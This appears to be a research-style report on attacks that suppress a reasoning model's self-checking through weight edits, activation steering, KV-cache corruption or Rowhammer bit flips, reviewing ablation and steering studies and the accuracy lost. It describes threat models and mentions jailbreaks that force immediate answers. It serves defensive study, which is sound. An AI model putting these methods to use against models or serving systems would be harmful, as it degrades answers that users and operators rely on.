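# Attacks on a reasoning model's internal state that disable its self-checking, and the defences against them

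## What is self-checking, and who could interfere with it from inside?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. It often checks its own work as it generates text. This self-checking includes testing intermediate results or the answer, finding mistakes and revising them. Researchers who study these models' internals can increase or reduce some of this behaviour in the laboratory, which raises the security question of whether an adversary who alters a model's internal state could suppress self-checking and leave the rest of the model working.

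*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a check that worked. A model calculating the mass of the chemical group OCH2CH3 writes "16 + 13 = 31?" The sum is wrong, and the 13 should be 29, the mass of two carbon atoms and five hydrogen atoms. The model then writes "Wait" and redoes the calculation as 16 + 29 = 45, which is right.

If the model had never written "Wait" and the 31 had stayed, the error might have had no effect. Lee and colleagues mapped how each step fed into later ones in 1,260 pieces of written reasoning, using language models for most of the labelling. In the reasoning models, only 14.4% of wrong steps carried through to a wrong final answer. Almost 80% fed into no final answer, and another 6% fed into a correct one. But these models were free to check themselves, and many of the wrong steps went unused because the model abandoned the line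 of work that contained them. The 14.4% figure therefore doesn't show how much damage wrong steps would do if self-checking were disabled.

In the same data, the models checked a step in mid-reasoning 19.1 times per piece of reasoning on average, and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was already correct 64% of the time and the replacement was correct 84% of the time, so a "Wait" does not prove that the model had made a mistake.

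### Inside the model: weights, activations and the cache

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it reads to produce the next. A reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers, so this working is input to everything it writes afterwards. After the model writes "Wait", for example, it is likely to recheck its last step.

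A model uses two sets of numbers to produce each token. The weights are fixed after training and determine how the model computes, so anyone who has them has the model. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes for a particular input. The model is a stack of layers, each of which modifies the activations from the layer below. Within a layer, units called attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens.

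An attention head works by comparison. For the current token it computes a list of numbers called a query, q. Every earlier token j has a key, k_j, and a value, v_j, which are also lists of numbers. The head compares the query with each key and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can read. The head outputs Σ_j a_j v_j, the sum of the values weighted by their shares. An earlier token's key therefore controls how much of its value the head adds to the output.

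The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache saves a great deal of computation, but it also gives the model a working memory that someone could corrupt. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, describe it as a persistent internal state that security research has largely treated as an implementation detail.

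Hosts often share parts of this memory between customers. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the same opening tokens always yield the same keys and values, so a server can compute them once and reuse them for every request with that opening. In the design the paper describes, the lookup depends only on the tokens, not on which customer sent them. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot are an obvious candidate for sharing because they precede every user's question.

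### Self-checking, safety checks and external checks

Researchers who study self-checking measure different behaviours. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels a step as verifying when the model double-checks its work without abandoning its path, and as backtracking when the model recognises an error or dead end and goes back. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, define backtracking more loosely, as dropping the current approach and trying another, whether or not the model has found a mistake. They compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks and found that the reasoning models backtracked and expressed uncertainty more often. A change in backtracking by their definition is only indirect evidence of a change in error correction.

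A check also does not have to appear in words, so counting the word "wait" will miss some checks. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Kim (2025) planted errors in chains of thought, and a range of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download, run and change) corrected them, sometimes acknowledging the error and sometimes without comment. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations and write no working. On 32% of the questions, such a model settled on one answer and later changed it. In 72% of these reversals it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, and in 52% it ended on the correct answer.

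It will also count some checks that achieve little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, often verify their first answer, but that in most cases the verification largely repeats the earlier reasoning.

A safety check, by contrast, is a model's internal assessment of whether it should refuse a request. A model can refuse properly and still make arithmetic errors, or correctly answer a request it should have refused. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes a similar distinction between attackers' aims. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system perform badly at its task, while in misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system will do. Accuracy and proper refusal can also diverge without an attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*,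 reproduces the abstract of a study in which harmless training in mathematics or code led several open-weight reasoning models to reason their way into complying with requests they recognised as harmful.

Much of the published work on tampering with models concerns refusals, but people often quote it as if it covered reasoning too. Showing that someone can remove a model's refusals doesn't show that they can stop it from catching an arithmetic slip. Studies that measure wrong answers don't necessarily test self-checking either. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) introduced memory errors into a running model and rightly scored correct answers and refusals separately. However, they ran the model with its reasoning mode off, so their results don't show how the errors would affect self-checking.

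In an external check, a program, a second model or a person tests the answer outside the model's own computation. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done largely by AI agents, gives as examples a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of code), a citation database and a separate verifier model. It argues that self-reflection works best alongside one of these, and cites experiments in which models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Kim's results conflict with this, at least for planted errors, and Kim concludes that models may be better at correcting themselves than the literature commonly shows. For security, the location of a check matters as much as its quality, because a fault in a model's activations can weaken the model's own check along with the reasoning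 being tested, but does not affect a unit test running on another machine.

### Four positions an adversary may hold

NIST classifies attackers on generative AI by what they control: the training data, the model itself, the documents it reads, or only the queries. It has no separate category for someone who rents space on the same hardware as the model. It helps to distinguish four positions from which an attacker could interfere with a model's internal state.

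**A person who has the weights** can change anything in the model, either by editing the weights themselves or by altering the activations each time it runs. Such a person may have downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a copy of a closed one. Venhoff and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to make backtracking more or less frequent in small open-weight versions of DeepSeek-R1. An edit to the weights stays in the edited copy, but steering lasts only while someone keeps applying it. Neither affects the copies that other people run, so the harm reaches others only if they rely on an altered model that the person has published or built into a service. Further training by downstream developers may not remove the problem, since NIST cites research in which hidden malicious behaviours survived both ordinary fine-tuning and additional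 safety training.

**An insider or intruder in the serving system** can tamper with the copy of the model that customers are using. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for proving that a host ran a model correctly, assumes an opponent who can alter weights, activations or prompts through compromised servers or injected code. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only the KV cache, for instance through compromised serving software. Because the prompt is unchanged, input filters would have nothing to detect. Their experiments degraded the output of older models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, but included no reasoning models, so they don't show whether such an attack would disable self-checking. Changes made from inside the serving system can last until the operator finds them, or until a restart or a fresh copy of the weights happens to remove them, and may affect every customer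 of the compromised machines.

**A tenant who shares the hardware.** Some cloud providers let several customers use one graphics processor. Yamamoto and Matsuura consider a tenant who has ordinary privileges and cannot read or modify the weights, the serving code or the prompts. This tenant can only flip a single bit in memory, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, through Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy access to some rows can disturb neighbouring ones. The flipped bit may be in a block of the KV cache that many requests share because they begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that one flip then affects every current and future request that reads the block. The corruption lasts as long as the block stays in the cache, and frequently used blocks tend to stay.

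The attack works only if the processor has a vulnerable type of memory, tenants share it without hardware partitions, and the error escapes detection. Yamamoto and Matsuura produced their bit flips in software and assumed that the attacker could choose which bit of a stored number to flip, but not which number.

A user who can only send input cannot change anything the host has stored. But every input shapes the model's activations, and a carefully chosen one might shift them in a way that makes self-checking less likely. The effect should end with the response or the conversation. Often only the sender gets a worse answer, so the attack would have little point. It is more serious when the text comes from someone else. An attacker may prepare a web page or document that an assistant later reads, a capability that NIST lists as resource control. The person who asked the question then bears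 the harm.

### Has anyone attacked self-checking in a deployed model?

Searches of research preprints and news on 6 December 2026 found no public incident or demonstration of an attack aimed at self-checking in a deployed model. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the searches were not exhaustive and such an attack could easily look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

The closest real event is a break-in at Hugging Face, a major host of open-weight models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models. The break-in still makes an intruder of this kind a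 realistic prospect. As for insiders, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports on an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, which concerns stolen information rather than altered computation.

The nearest published attacks affect the written reasoning as a whole. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) covers attacks that make a model skip its written reasoning and answer directly, which removes any checking that would have happened there. This is much blunter than stopping a model from catching its errors while it still reasons at its usual length, and an operator could notice the missing text. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) covers the opposite failure. In controlled experiments, adversarial inputs drove reasoning models into excessive reflection or endless loops, which wastes computing time and could disrupt a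 service.

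## Where in a model does self-checking take place?

An adversary could disable a model's self-checking without damaging its other abilities only if the checking is separable from them. If it depends on a handful of components, a small change could disable it. If much of the network contributes, or several mechanisms can each check the work, a small change would probably have little effect and a large one would damage other abilities too.

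The evidence that self-checking is concentrated in a few parts of a model comes largely from one experiment. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025, not the group behind *ReasoningFlow*) trained a small model on a number puzzle, then disabled its self-checking by switching off three of its 576 attention heads. They got a quite different result with a larger, general-purpose model.

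### A model that marks its own attempts

The puzzle, CountDown, is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on three or four given numbers. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its working in the required format.

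This kind of training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which is usually a drawback but was useful here. The model learned to write every solution as a series of attempts, each followed by a verdict in brackets, either "(this works)" or, for a failed attempt to reach 28, "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where the model would judge each attempt, and could examine its activations just before it did. This would be harder with ordinary written reasoning, where a check can come anywhere and in any wording.

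The puzzle also made the mechanism easier to guess. The target number is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by comparing the result with it. Attention heads were the obvious place to look because they fetch information from earlier tokens.

The researchers began with probes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

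p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Lee and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to tell solved attempts from unsolved ones, using 327,680 examples. Probes after the first few layers were usually more than 90% accurate.

A probe can detect information in the activations that the model never uses, so that result doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe found. The labels also matched the model's own verdict words, so the probe may have detected the coming verdict rather than whether the sum was correct. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations in a few examples. In one, the target was 46, but the model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" In another, it called a wrong result correct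 and then went back to searching. The researchers present these as illustrations and ran no systematic test.

### Switching off three heads

Ablation gives stronger evidence than observing what a head attends to. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains, the experimenter removes a head, measures the change in performance, and infers whether the task needs that head. Observation alone can't establish this, because a head may attend to something that has no influence on the answer.

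In the CountDown model, 33 heads attended to the target when a correct result appeared, most of them in the first half of the layers. Later layers contained units that promote words such as "success" or "failed". When the researchers switched off the heads, activity in most of the "success" units fell sharply, often to zero or below. This suggests that the heads first detect that the result matches the target, and the later units then help turn that match into a verdict. The "success" units can't be solely responsible for the second step, because when they were switched off and the heads were left on, the model became less certain but "this" remained its most likely next word.

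The main test used 300 puzzles that the unaltered model had solved and had recognised as solved. The model wrote 100 tokens for each puzzle, and the researchers switched off the chosen heads whenever it was about to give a verdict. They counted the intervention as a full success if the model found a correct solution but never accepted it, and as a partial success if the model first rejected the solution and later accepted it. Switching off all 33 heads worked almost every time, as did switching off just three. The altered model marked correct solutions as wrong and kept searching indefinitely. For comparison, the researchers also switched off random sets of the same number of heads, averaging the results over five draws.

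The altered model rejected right answers and kept searching endlessly, which is easy to notice. The test doesn't show whether it would also accept wrong answers, which would matter more to anyone relying on the model. It also doesn't show how well the model would do the arithmetic without these heads, since they were off only while it was judging its answers.

Ablation can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of programming it on a copying task. One natural way acts after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it doesn't isolate any single head. Its importance scores for the heads were almost uncorrelated with those from a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common. The paper also recommends using a measure that hasn't hit its floor or ceiling, and running matched controls on data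 that wasn't used to choose the heads.

By these standards, the CountDown experiment does fairly well. Lee and colleagues removed each head's own contribution, which avoids the mixing problem. But they chose the number of heads using the same kind of score they report. Random heads are also a lenient comparison, because most heads in the model pay little attention to the target. An effect this large is unlikely to be an accident, but the exact figure of three heads deserves less weight.

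### Why a necessary part is not the whole mechanism

When Lee and colleagues ranked the heads in other ways, they found other sets that also disabled checking, several with between 8 and 17 heads. They conclude that they found a critical component and not the full circuit (the complete set of parts and connections that carries out the task).

Ablation can show that checking fails without certain heads, but not that those heads are enough to do the checking or that nothing else takes part. It can also miss parts that matter. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will wrongly rule out both.

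Redundancy of this kind could explain the researchers' results with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1 by training on its outputs. They gave it five worked examples so that it would solve CountDown puzzles in the same rigid format. In this model, 552 of the 1,920 heads attended to the target. The researchers narrowed these to 351, about 18% of all the heads, compared with 0.5% in the CountDown model.

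Even then, most successes were partial. The model would label a correct solution as wrong and then write, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." When the researchers switched off a much smaller set of heads, checking failed completely in only 0.4% of cases and briefly in another 25%. When they switched off a larger set, the model often stopped following the format at all. They found no set of heads in this model that they could switch off to disable checking cleanly.

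The two models are hard to compare directly because they differ in size and training, the larger one needed worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers adapted a probe from the small model instead of training a new one. A better search might find fewer than 351 heads. The recovery may not mean that the model can check its work without those heads. If the researchers followed the earlier procedure, they turned the heads off only while the model gave its verdict, and the heads were working again by the time it wrote "Wait". The recovery would then show only that the model gets a second chance to check, which the CountDown model's rigid format seldom allowed.

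A test on the original Qwen2.5-3B, before its CountDown training, separates the effect of training from that of size. Switching off the 33 heads still disrupted checking almost every time, counting partial successes, but switching off the three heads worked less well than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism that was already there and concentrated it in a few heads.

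### Checking against the prompt and checking against knowledge

CountDown is also unusual because the model can check its result against a number in the prompt, which Lee and colleagues call context-based verification. Many tasks give the model nothing to compare with. To check its figure for the mass of a chemical group, for example, a model has to use what it learned about atomic masses in training, or redo the sum. The researchers call this prior-based verification. Heads that look up a target in the prompt would have no target to find in these tasks. The researchers suspect that prior-based verification relies on patterns of activation similar to those in context-based verification, but say it is less obvious where they would appear.

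Work on simple arithmetic shows that comparing results can be quite separate from recomputing them. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution and judged whether the solution was valid. Less than 0.1% of the connections between a model's components were enough to reproduce its judgements. These components included attention heads, called consistency heads, that compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer.

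The models could therefore detect the error when a solution stated that 5 + 8 = 13 but concluded that Jane has 16 apples. They did badly when the solution made the same mistake in both places, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that Jane has 16 apples. One model judged only 12% of these cases correctly, although all four could do the sum without error. The study attributes the failure to the model comparing the digits in its middle layers, before the correct sum has fully formed in the higher ones. Copying activations from a high layer into a low one repaired most of the failure in that model.

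This is independent evidence that a check can depend on a few heads, and it comes from models that weren't trained on CountDown. But the task was very narrow. All the problems added two single-digit numbers and followed one of eight templates, and the models judged solutions they were given instead of checking their own work as they wrote. Narrow tasks, as well as narrow training, may make checking look concentrated.

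### Reading correctness from activations

For models that reason freely about varied problems, most of the evidence comes from probes. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They split each chain of thought into passages that each ended in an intermediate answer, had another language model label each answer as right or wrong, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each passage.

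The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from just under 0.7 on some logic puzzles to over 0.9 on competition mathematics. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Many of the best probes were linear. The activations carried some information about whether an answer would be right well before the model had written it. A probe on a comparable non-reasoning model did much worse, so training on long reasoning may strengthen the signal.

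The signal doesn't seem to be a universal marker of truth. In one of the models, a probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles. The models also seem to use the signal poorly. When Zhang and colleagues stopped one model as soon as a probe rated its answer as very likely to be correct, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy (88.2% against 88.6%).

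Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that they couldn't change a model's reasoning by changing this signal. Their probes predicted whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.977 in a 72-billion-parameter model and 0.852 in a distilled reasoning model. The stated confidence of the main model they studied was little help in spotting errors, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when the reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

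Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to get better answers. Steering the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and at high strength it lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by six points. Choosing among several answers by their probe scores did worse than a majority vote. Asking the model to revise the answers that the probe had flagged did not improve accuracy. Replacing activations with those from a correct run damaged the reasoning, in one case reducing accuracy to zero. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but can't correct them.

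Their experiments support a narrower conclusion than that phrase suggests. They measured whether answers improved, not how often the model rechecked its work, so the signal could still help trigger a check that then fails. They also ran these interventions on two small non-reasoning models. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an accurate probe has located the checking mechanism, so an attacker who can read the signal may not have found anything to switch off.

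Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open-weight models. In the three distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the written reasoning usually carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of the school mathematics problems. These three models openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so much more often.

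These models seem able to correct an error after the written reasoning has ended, without writing "Wait". The effect persisted on newly written problems, so memorised answers don't explain it. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply ignoring their reasoning and starting again. An intervention that stops a model from backtracking in writing might leave this ability intact.

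This correction may matter little outside the laboratory, however. When no errors were planted, wrong reasoning led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems. For the model with the highest rate, that was about one in nine of the cases where its reasoning was wrong. A planted error is presumably easier to correct than one the model made itself, because the model could have done the altered step correctly.

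### Directions linked to backtracking

Other researchers have looked for directions, which are patterns across all the activations in a layer, instead of single heads. Venhoff and colleagues collected reasoning on 500 tasks in ten categories and used a language model to label the sentences in which the distilled models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the overall average activations from the average where the behaviour occurred. The directions had their strongest effects in the middle layers. Steering along them changed how often the models showed each behaviour on 50 new tasks. The directions for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped moderately, while most of the others were largely distinct. The automatic labels contained some errors, and the study covered only distilled models.

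Many heads and layers can contribute to a single direction that controls a behaviour, and many later parts of the model can respond to it. So even if one vector changes how often a model backtracks, the mechanism behind backtracking may extend over much of the network, not just a small group of components.

In a follow-up study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, with a reasoning model built on it. They computed a backtracking direction from the original model's activations. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have that effect on the original. This suggests that training for reasoning gave a new use to something the original model already represented, much as Lee and colleagues suspect of their CountDown heads.

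The direction seems to stand for something more abstract than the word "wait", since it didn't simply make that word more likely. It also didn't account for all the backtracking, because the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes carried on when it was present. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together, though they examined only one reasoning model.

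The largest recent study supports the same conclusion. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes a model stop instead of going over its answer again. They examined three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

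They found two directions that influence backtracking. One separates moments when the model reports high confidence from moments when it reports low confidence, and the other separates final proposals from earlier ones. Changing either direction changes the probability that the next word will be one like "Wait" or "But". The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Changing the confidence direction also affected the model's reported confidence much more than changing the final-proposal direction did. So there are at least two ways to influence backtracking in these models.

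In two of the models, activations further along the confidence direction tended to go with stopping, but the third, a distilled model, showed no such correlation. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering shows how a direction can affect a model, but doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction without steering.

### Is concentration typical?

Self-checking in general reasoning models probably does not depend on just a few attention heads. The result with three heads came from a model trained on one puzzle, in a rigid format, with the target in the prompt. The same three heads mattered less before that training, and in the 14-billion-weight model, disabling even 351 heads usually disrupted the check only for a moment. The arithmetic study shows that a few heads can govern a check without specialised training, but its task was so simple that comparing digits is nearly enough.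 For general reasoning models, the evidence favours several overlapping signals and, in some of them, silent correction as well.

This conclusion is still tentative. The larger studies from 2026 used probes and directions, and none repeated the test of switching off heads on a bigger reasoning model. Lee and colleagues repeated it on only one general model, with a puzzle whose target was again in the prompt. Nobody in these studies switched off heads while a model checked a claim against its own knowledge. All the models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion weights, well short of the strongest systems in use.

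Having many self-checking components would offer limited protection against an attacker who can alter activations directly, because the attacker could push along a direction that many components share without having to find the components. The directions found so far change how often a model backtracks or restates its answer. Much of this backtracking only repeats an answer the model already has, so less backtracking may reduce accuracy only slightly.

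## How much is lost when self-checking is turned down?

Published estimates of how much self-checking matters vary widely. In one experiment, two small models lost 35 and 44 percentage points of accuracy when researchers made them answer without reflecting on problems in which every worked solution contained a planted error. When researchers remove checks to save computing time, they test on ordinary problems, where most first answers are already right, and the loss is usually below four points and sometimes too small to measure.

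### Finding the error in a supplied solution

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) report the large losses in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, which have about 3 and 4 billion weights and are not reasoning models. They gave each model a school mathematics problem and a worked solution containing a deliberate error, added a short cue to the end of the solution, and let the model continue.

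Some cues, such as "wait", invited the model to reconsider, which Chang and colleagues call triggered reflection. Others were neutral symbols (intrinsic reflection) or instructions to answer at once (no reflection). Reflection is broader than self-checking, since it often includes trying a different approach. The table shows the average accuracy they report for the three cues at each level.

| Cue | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
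|---|---|---|
| Reconsider | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| Neutral | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer at once | 5.1% | 14.7% |

The 58.6% may be a slip, because the three scores behind it average 60.3%. The difference doesn't affect the pattern.

The accuracy in the bottom row can't be attributed to the loss of self-checking alone, because a model that has to answer at once also can't finish an incomplete solution. In one problem, Janet has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each, and the supplied solution concludes that she makes $9. A model that answers at once gives 9, but one that keeps writing can reach 18 by doing the missing multiplication, whether or not it has detected a mistake. All four of the paper's mathematics examples leave out the last operation in this way. The scoring also favoured longer responses, because it counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

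The gap between the top two rows is a better measure of the value of checking, since the model could keep writing in both cases. It is about 10 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 25 for Gemma3-4B. Even these figures probably overestimate the value of checking in ordinary use, because every supplied solution was wrong and the models never had a correct conclusion that checking could confirm or spoil. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this setup makes reflection "essential rather than redundant".

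They also chose to study how a model checks reasoning from another source rather than its own. The two can differ a great deal. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, models often recovered from errors the researchers had planted but rarely from their own.

### Is checking easier to suppress than to induce?

Chang and colleagues then used activation steering to push the models from one level towards another, in both directions. They tested this on the mathematics problems and on a second set that involved predicting the output of short programs.

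Pushing the model towards reflection generally raised accuracy, though by less than a written cue did. Pushing it away from reflection had a larger effect, lowering accuracy. Chang and colleagues conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce. They suggest that a model can skip reflection by giving the answer it already has, but to reflect it must go back through its reasoning and find the fault.

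Chang and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this. Many jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, press the model to respond immediately, which they argue disables its internal error-checking. They also suggest that strengthening reflection could help defend against jailbreaks. However, their experiments measured the correction of mistakes in arithmetic and code. They included no harmful requests, so they did not test safety checks.

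The asymmetry may also have a simpler explanation, which is that disturbing a model's activations more often worsens its answers than improves them. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help show whether the reflection direction is special, but Chang and colleagues don't report one.

Studies of reasoning models give mixed results. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered three open-weight reasoning models towards and away from reflection. On competition mathematics, their 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points when they suppressed reflection and gained 0.9 when they induced it with equal strength. The loss was larger than the gain, which agrees with the asymmetry, although both effects are small. Induction had the larger effect on length. On school mathematics, it made the same model's reasoning 124% longer, while suppression made it 35% shorter.

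In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) induced reflection in a non-reasoning model with 7 billion weights, which raised its score from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also steered two small reasoning models on three sets of problems. Suppressing reflection lowered these models' accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.9 points, and inducing it raised their accuracy by between 0.8 and 7.5. These figures don't compare steering of equal strength, because Zhu and colleagues tuned the strength on a sample of the problems. The induced reflection also came with longer answers, so some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning of other kinds.

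Suppression had the larger effect on accuracy when every solution contained an error and the alternative to reflecting was to stop. With reasoning models on ordinary problems, the result depends on the model, the task and what the researchers measure, so the asymmetry is not a general rule.

### Removing checks to save computing time

Checking takes a lot of computation. In the 8-billion-weight model that Yan and colleagues studied, reflection took up 23% of the reasoning text on school mathematics and 36% on MATH-500. To reduce this computation, researchers have tried to remove checks without losing accuracy. Their aim is the opposite of an attacker's, but their experiments measure what a model loses when it checks less.

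In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label rechecks in the reasoning of four open-weight models on competition mathematics. They defined a recheck as a test of a result the model already has, and treated changes of strategy separately. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks did not correct an error.

In some of those cases there may have been an error to correct, because GPT-5 was instructed to use the same category for a recheck that missed a real error, tested the wrong thing or introduced a new mistake. The share of rechecks that corrected an error also varies between samples. When a person labelled 1,000 reflective steps, 54 of the 482 rechecks, or 11%, had corrected one. The share was about 30% in a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks from the models' work on older competition problems. Long and colleagues don't explain the difference.

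The researchers then tried suppressing every recheck they could detect. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, they inserted a short instruction to move on. Unlike steering, this changed the model's activations only indirectly, through the text it was reading. Over five sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 1.7 in QwQ-32B and 2.5 in a distilled 7-billion-weight model. The reasoning became only 11% to 13% shorter. Losses were larger on some of the hardest problems, reaching 4.4 points for QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

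These figures may understate what self-checking contributes, because the models sometimes ignored the note and started the check again. The researchers also deliberately left changes of strategy alone, some of which also fix mistakes.

A more selective version of the method changed average accuracy by only −0.9 to +0.6 points and made the reasoning 8% to 9% shorter. Long and colleagues looked up similar passages in their collection and suppressed a recheck only if rechecks in those passages had rarely found errors. The abstract reports that the method shortens reasoning by up to 20.3%, but in the detailed results that figure comes from suppressing every recheck. The largest reduction from the selective version was 16.8%, on one model and one set of problems.

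The other efficiency study of this kind, *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reports a similar result. Suppressing reflections that only affirm earlier work shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and sometimes improved performance. A drop in the number of checks is therefore weak evidence of harm, because the harm depends on which checks were removed and whether they would have found errors.

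### The difference between the first answer and the last

Another way to estimate the value of checking is to compare the first answer a model reaches with the one it finally gives. Kang, Deng and colleagues did this in *First Try Matters* (2025) for eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights, using 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each. A language model located every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and a program marked those answers right or wrong.

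The models' final answers were on average only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than their first answers across five sets of mathematics problems. One model gained 8.6 points on a set of olympiad problems, but in three of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, the final answers were slightly less accurate than the first.

Kang and colleagues also tested the effect directly by stopping Qwen3-8B soon after it reached its first answer. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, close to the 3.5 points that the comparison had suggested for that model, which makes the estimate more credible. But the estimate covers only checks made after the first complete answer, and leaves out any errors that a model catches earlier. The experiment by Long and colleagues includes some of those earlier checks but also later ones, so the two losses can't simply be added together.

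The steering experiments by Yan and colleagues are closest to what an attacker with access to the activations could do. Their strongest suppression of self-checking lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems by between 0.1 and 3.8 points. Scores generally fell less in larger models. In three models of the same family, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, scores on school mathematics fell by 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1 points.

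Outside mathematics, the 8-billion-weight model lost 7.7 points on high-school computer science and 6.4 on professional accounting, while the scores of the two larger models changed by less than one point on the same subjects. Some of these losses may have nothing to do with checking, because in the two smaller models of the family, suppression removed 34% to 44% of the other text as well as 75% to 85% of the reflective text.

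Turning down self-checking probably lowers reasoning models' scores on ordinary mathematics problems by about one to four points. This estimate is less certain for other subjects. None of these experiments covered long tasks in which a model acts over many steps, where an uncaught error could affect everything that follows.

### Why planted errors make checking look so valuable

The large and small losses are compatible, because the value of checking depends on how often the first answer is wrong. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong at first, c the share of those that checking would correct, and s the share of right answers that checking would spoil. If checking stops, the loss of accuracy is:

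loss = w × c − (1 − w) × s

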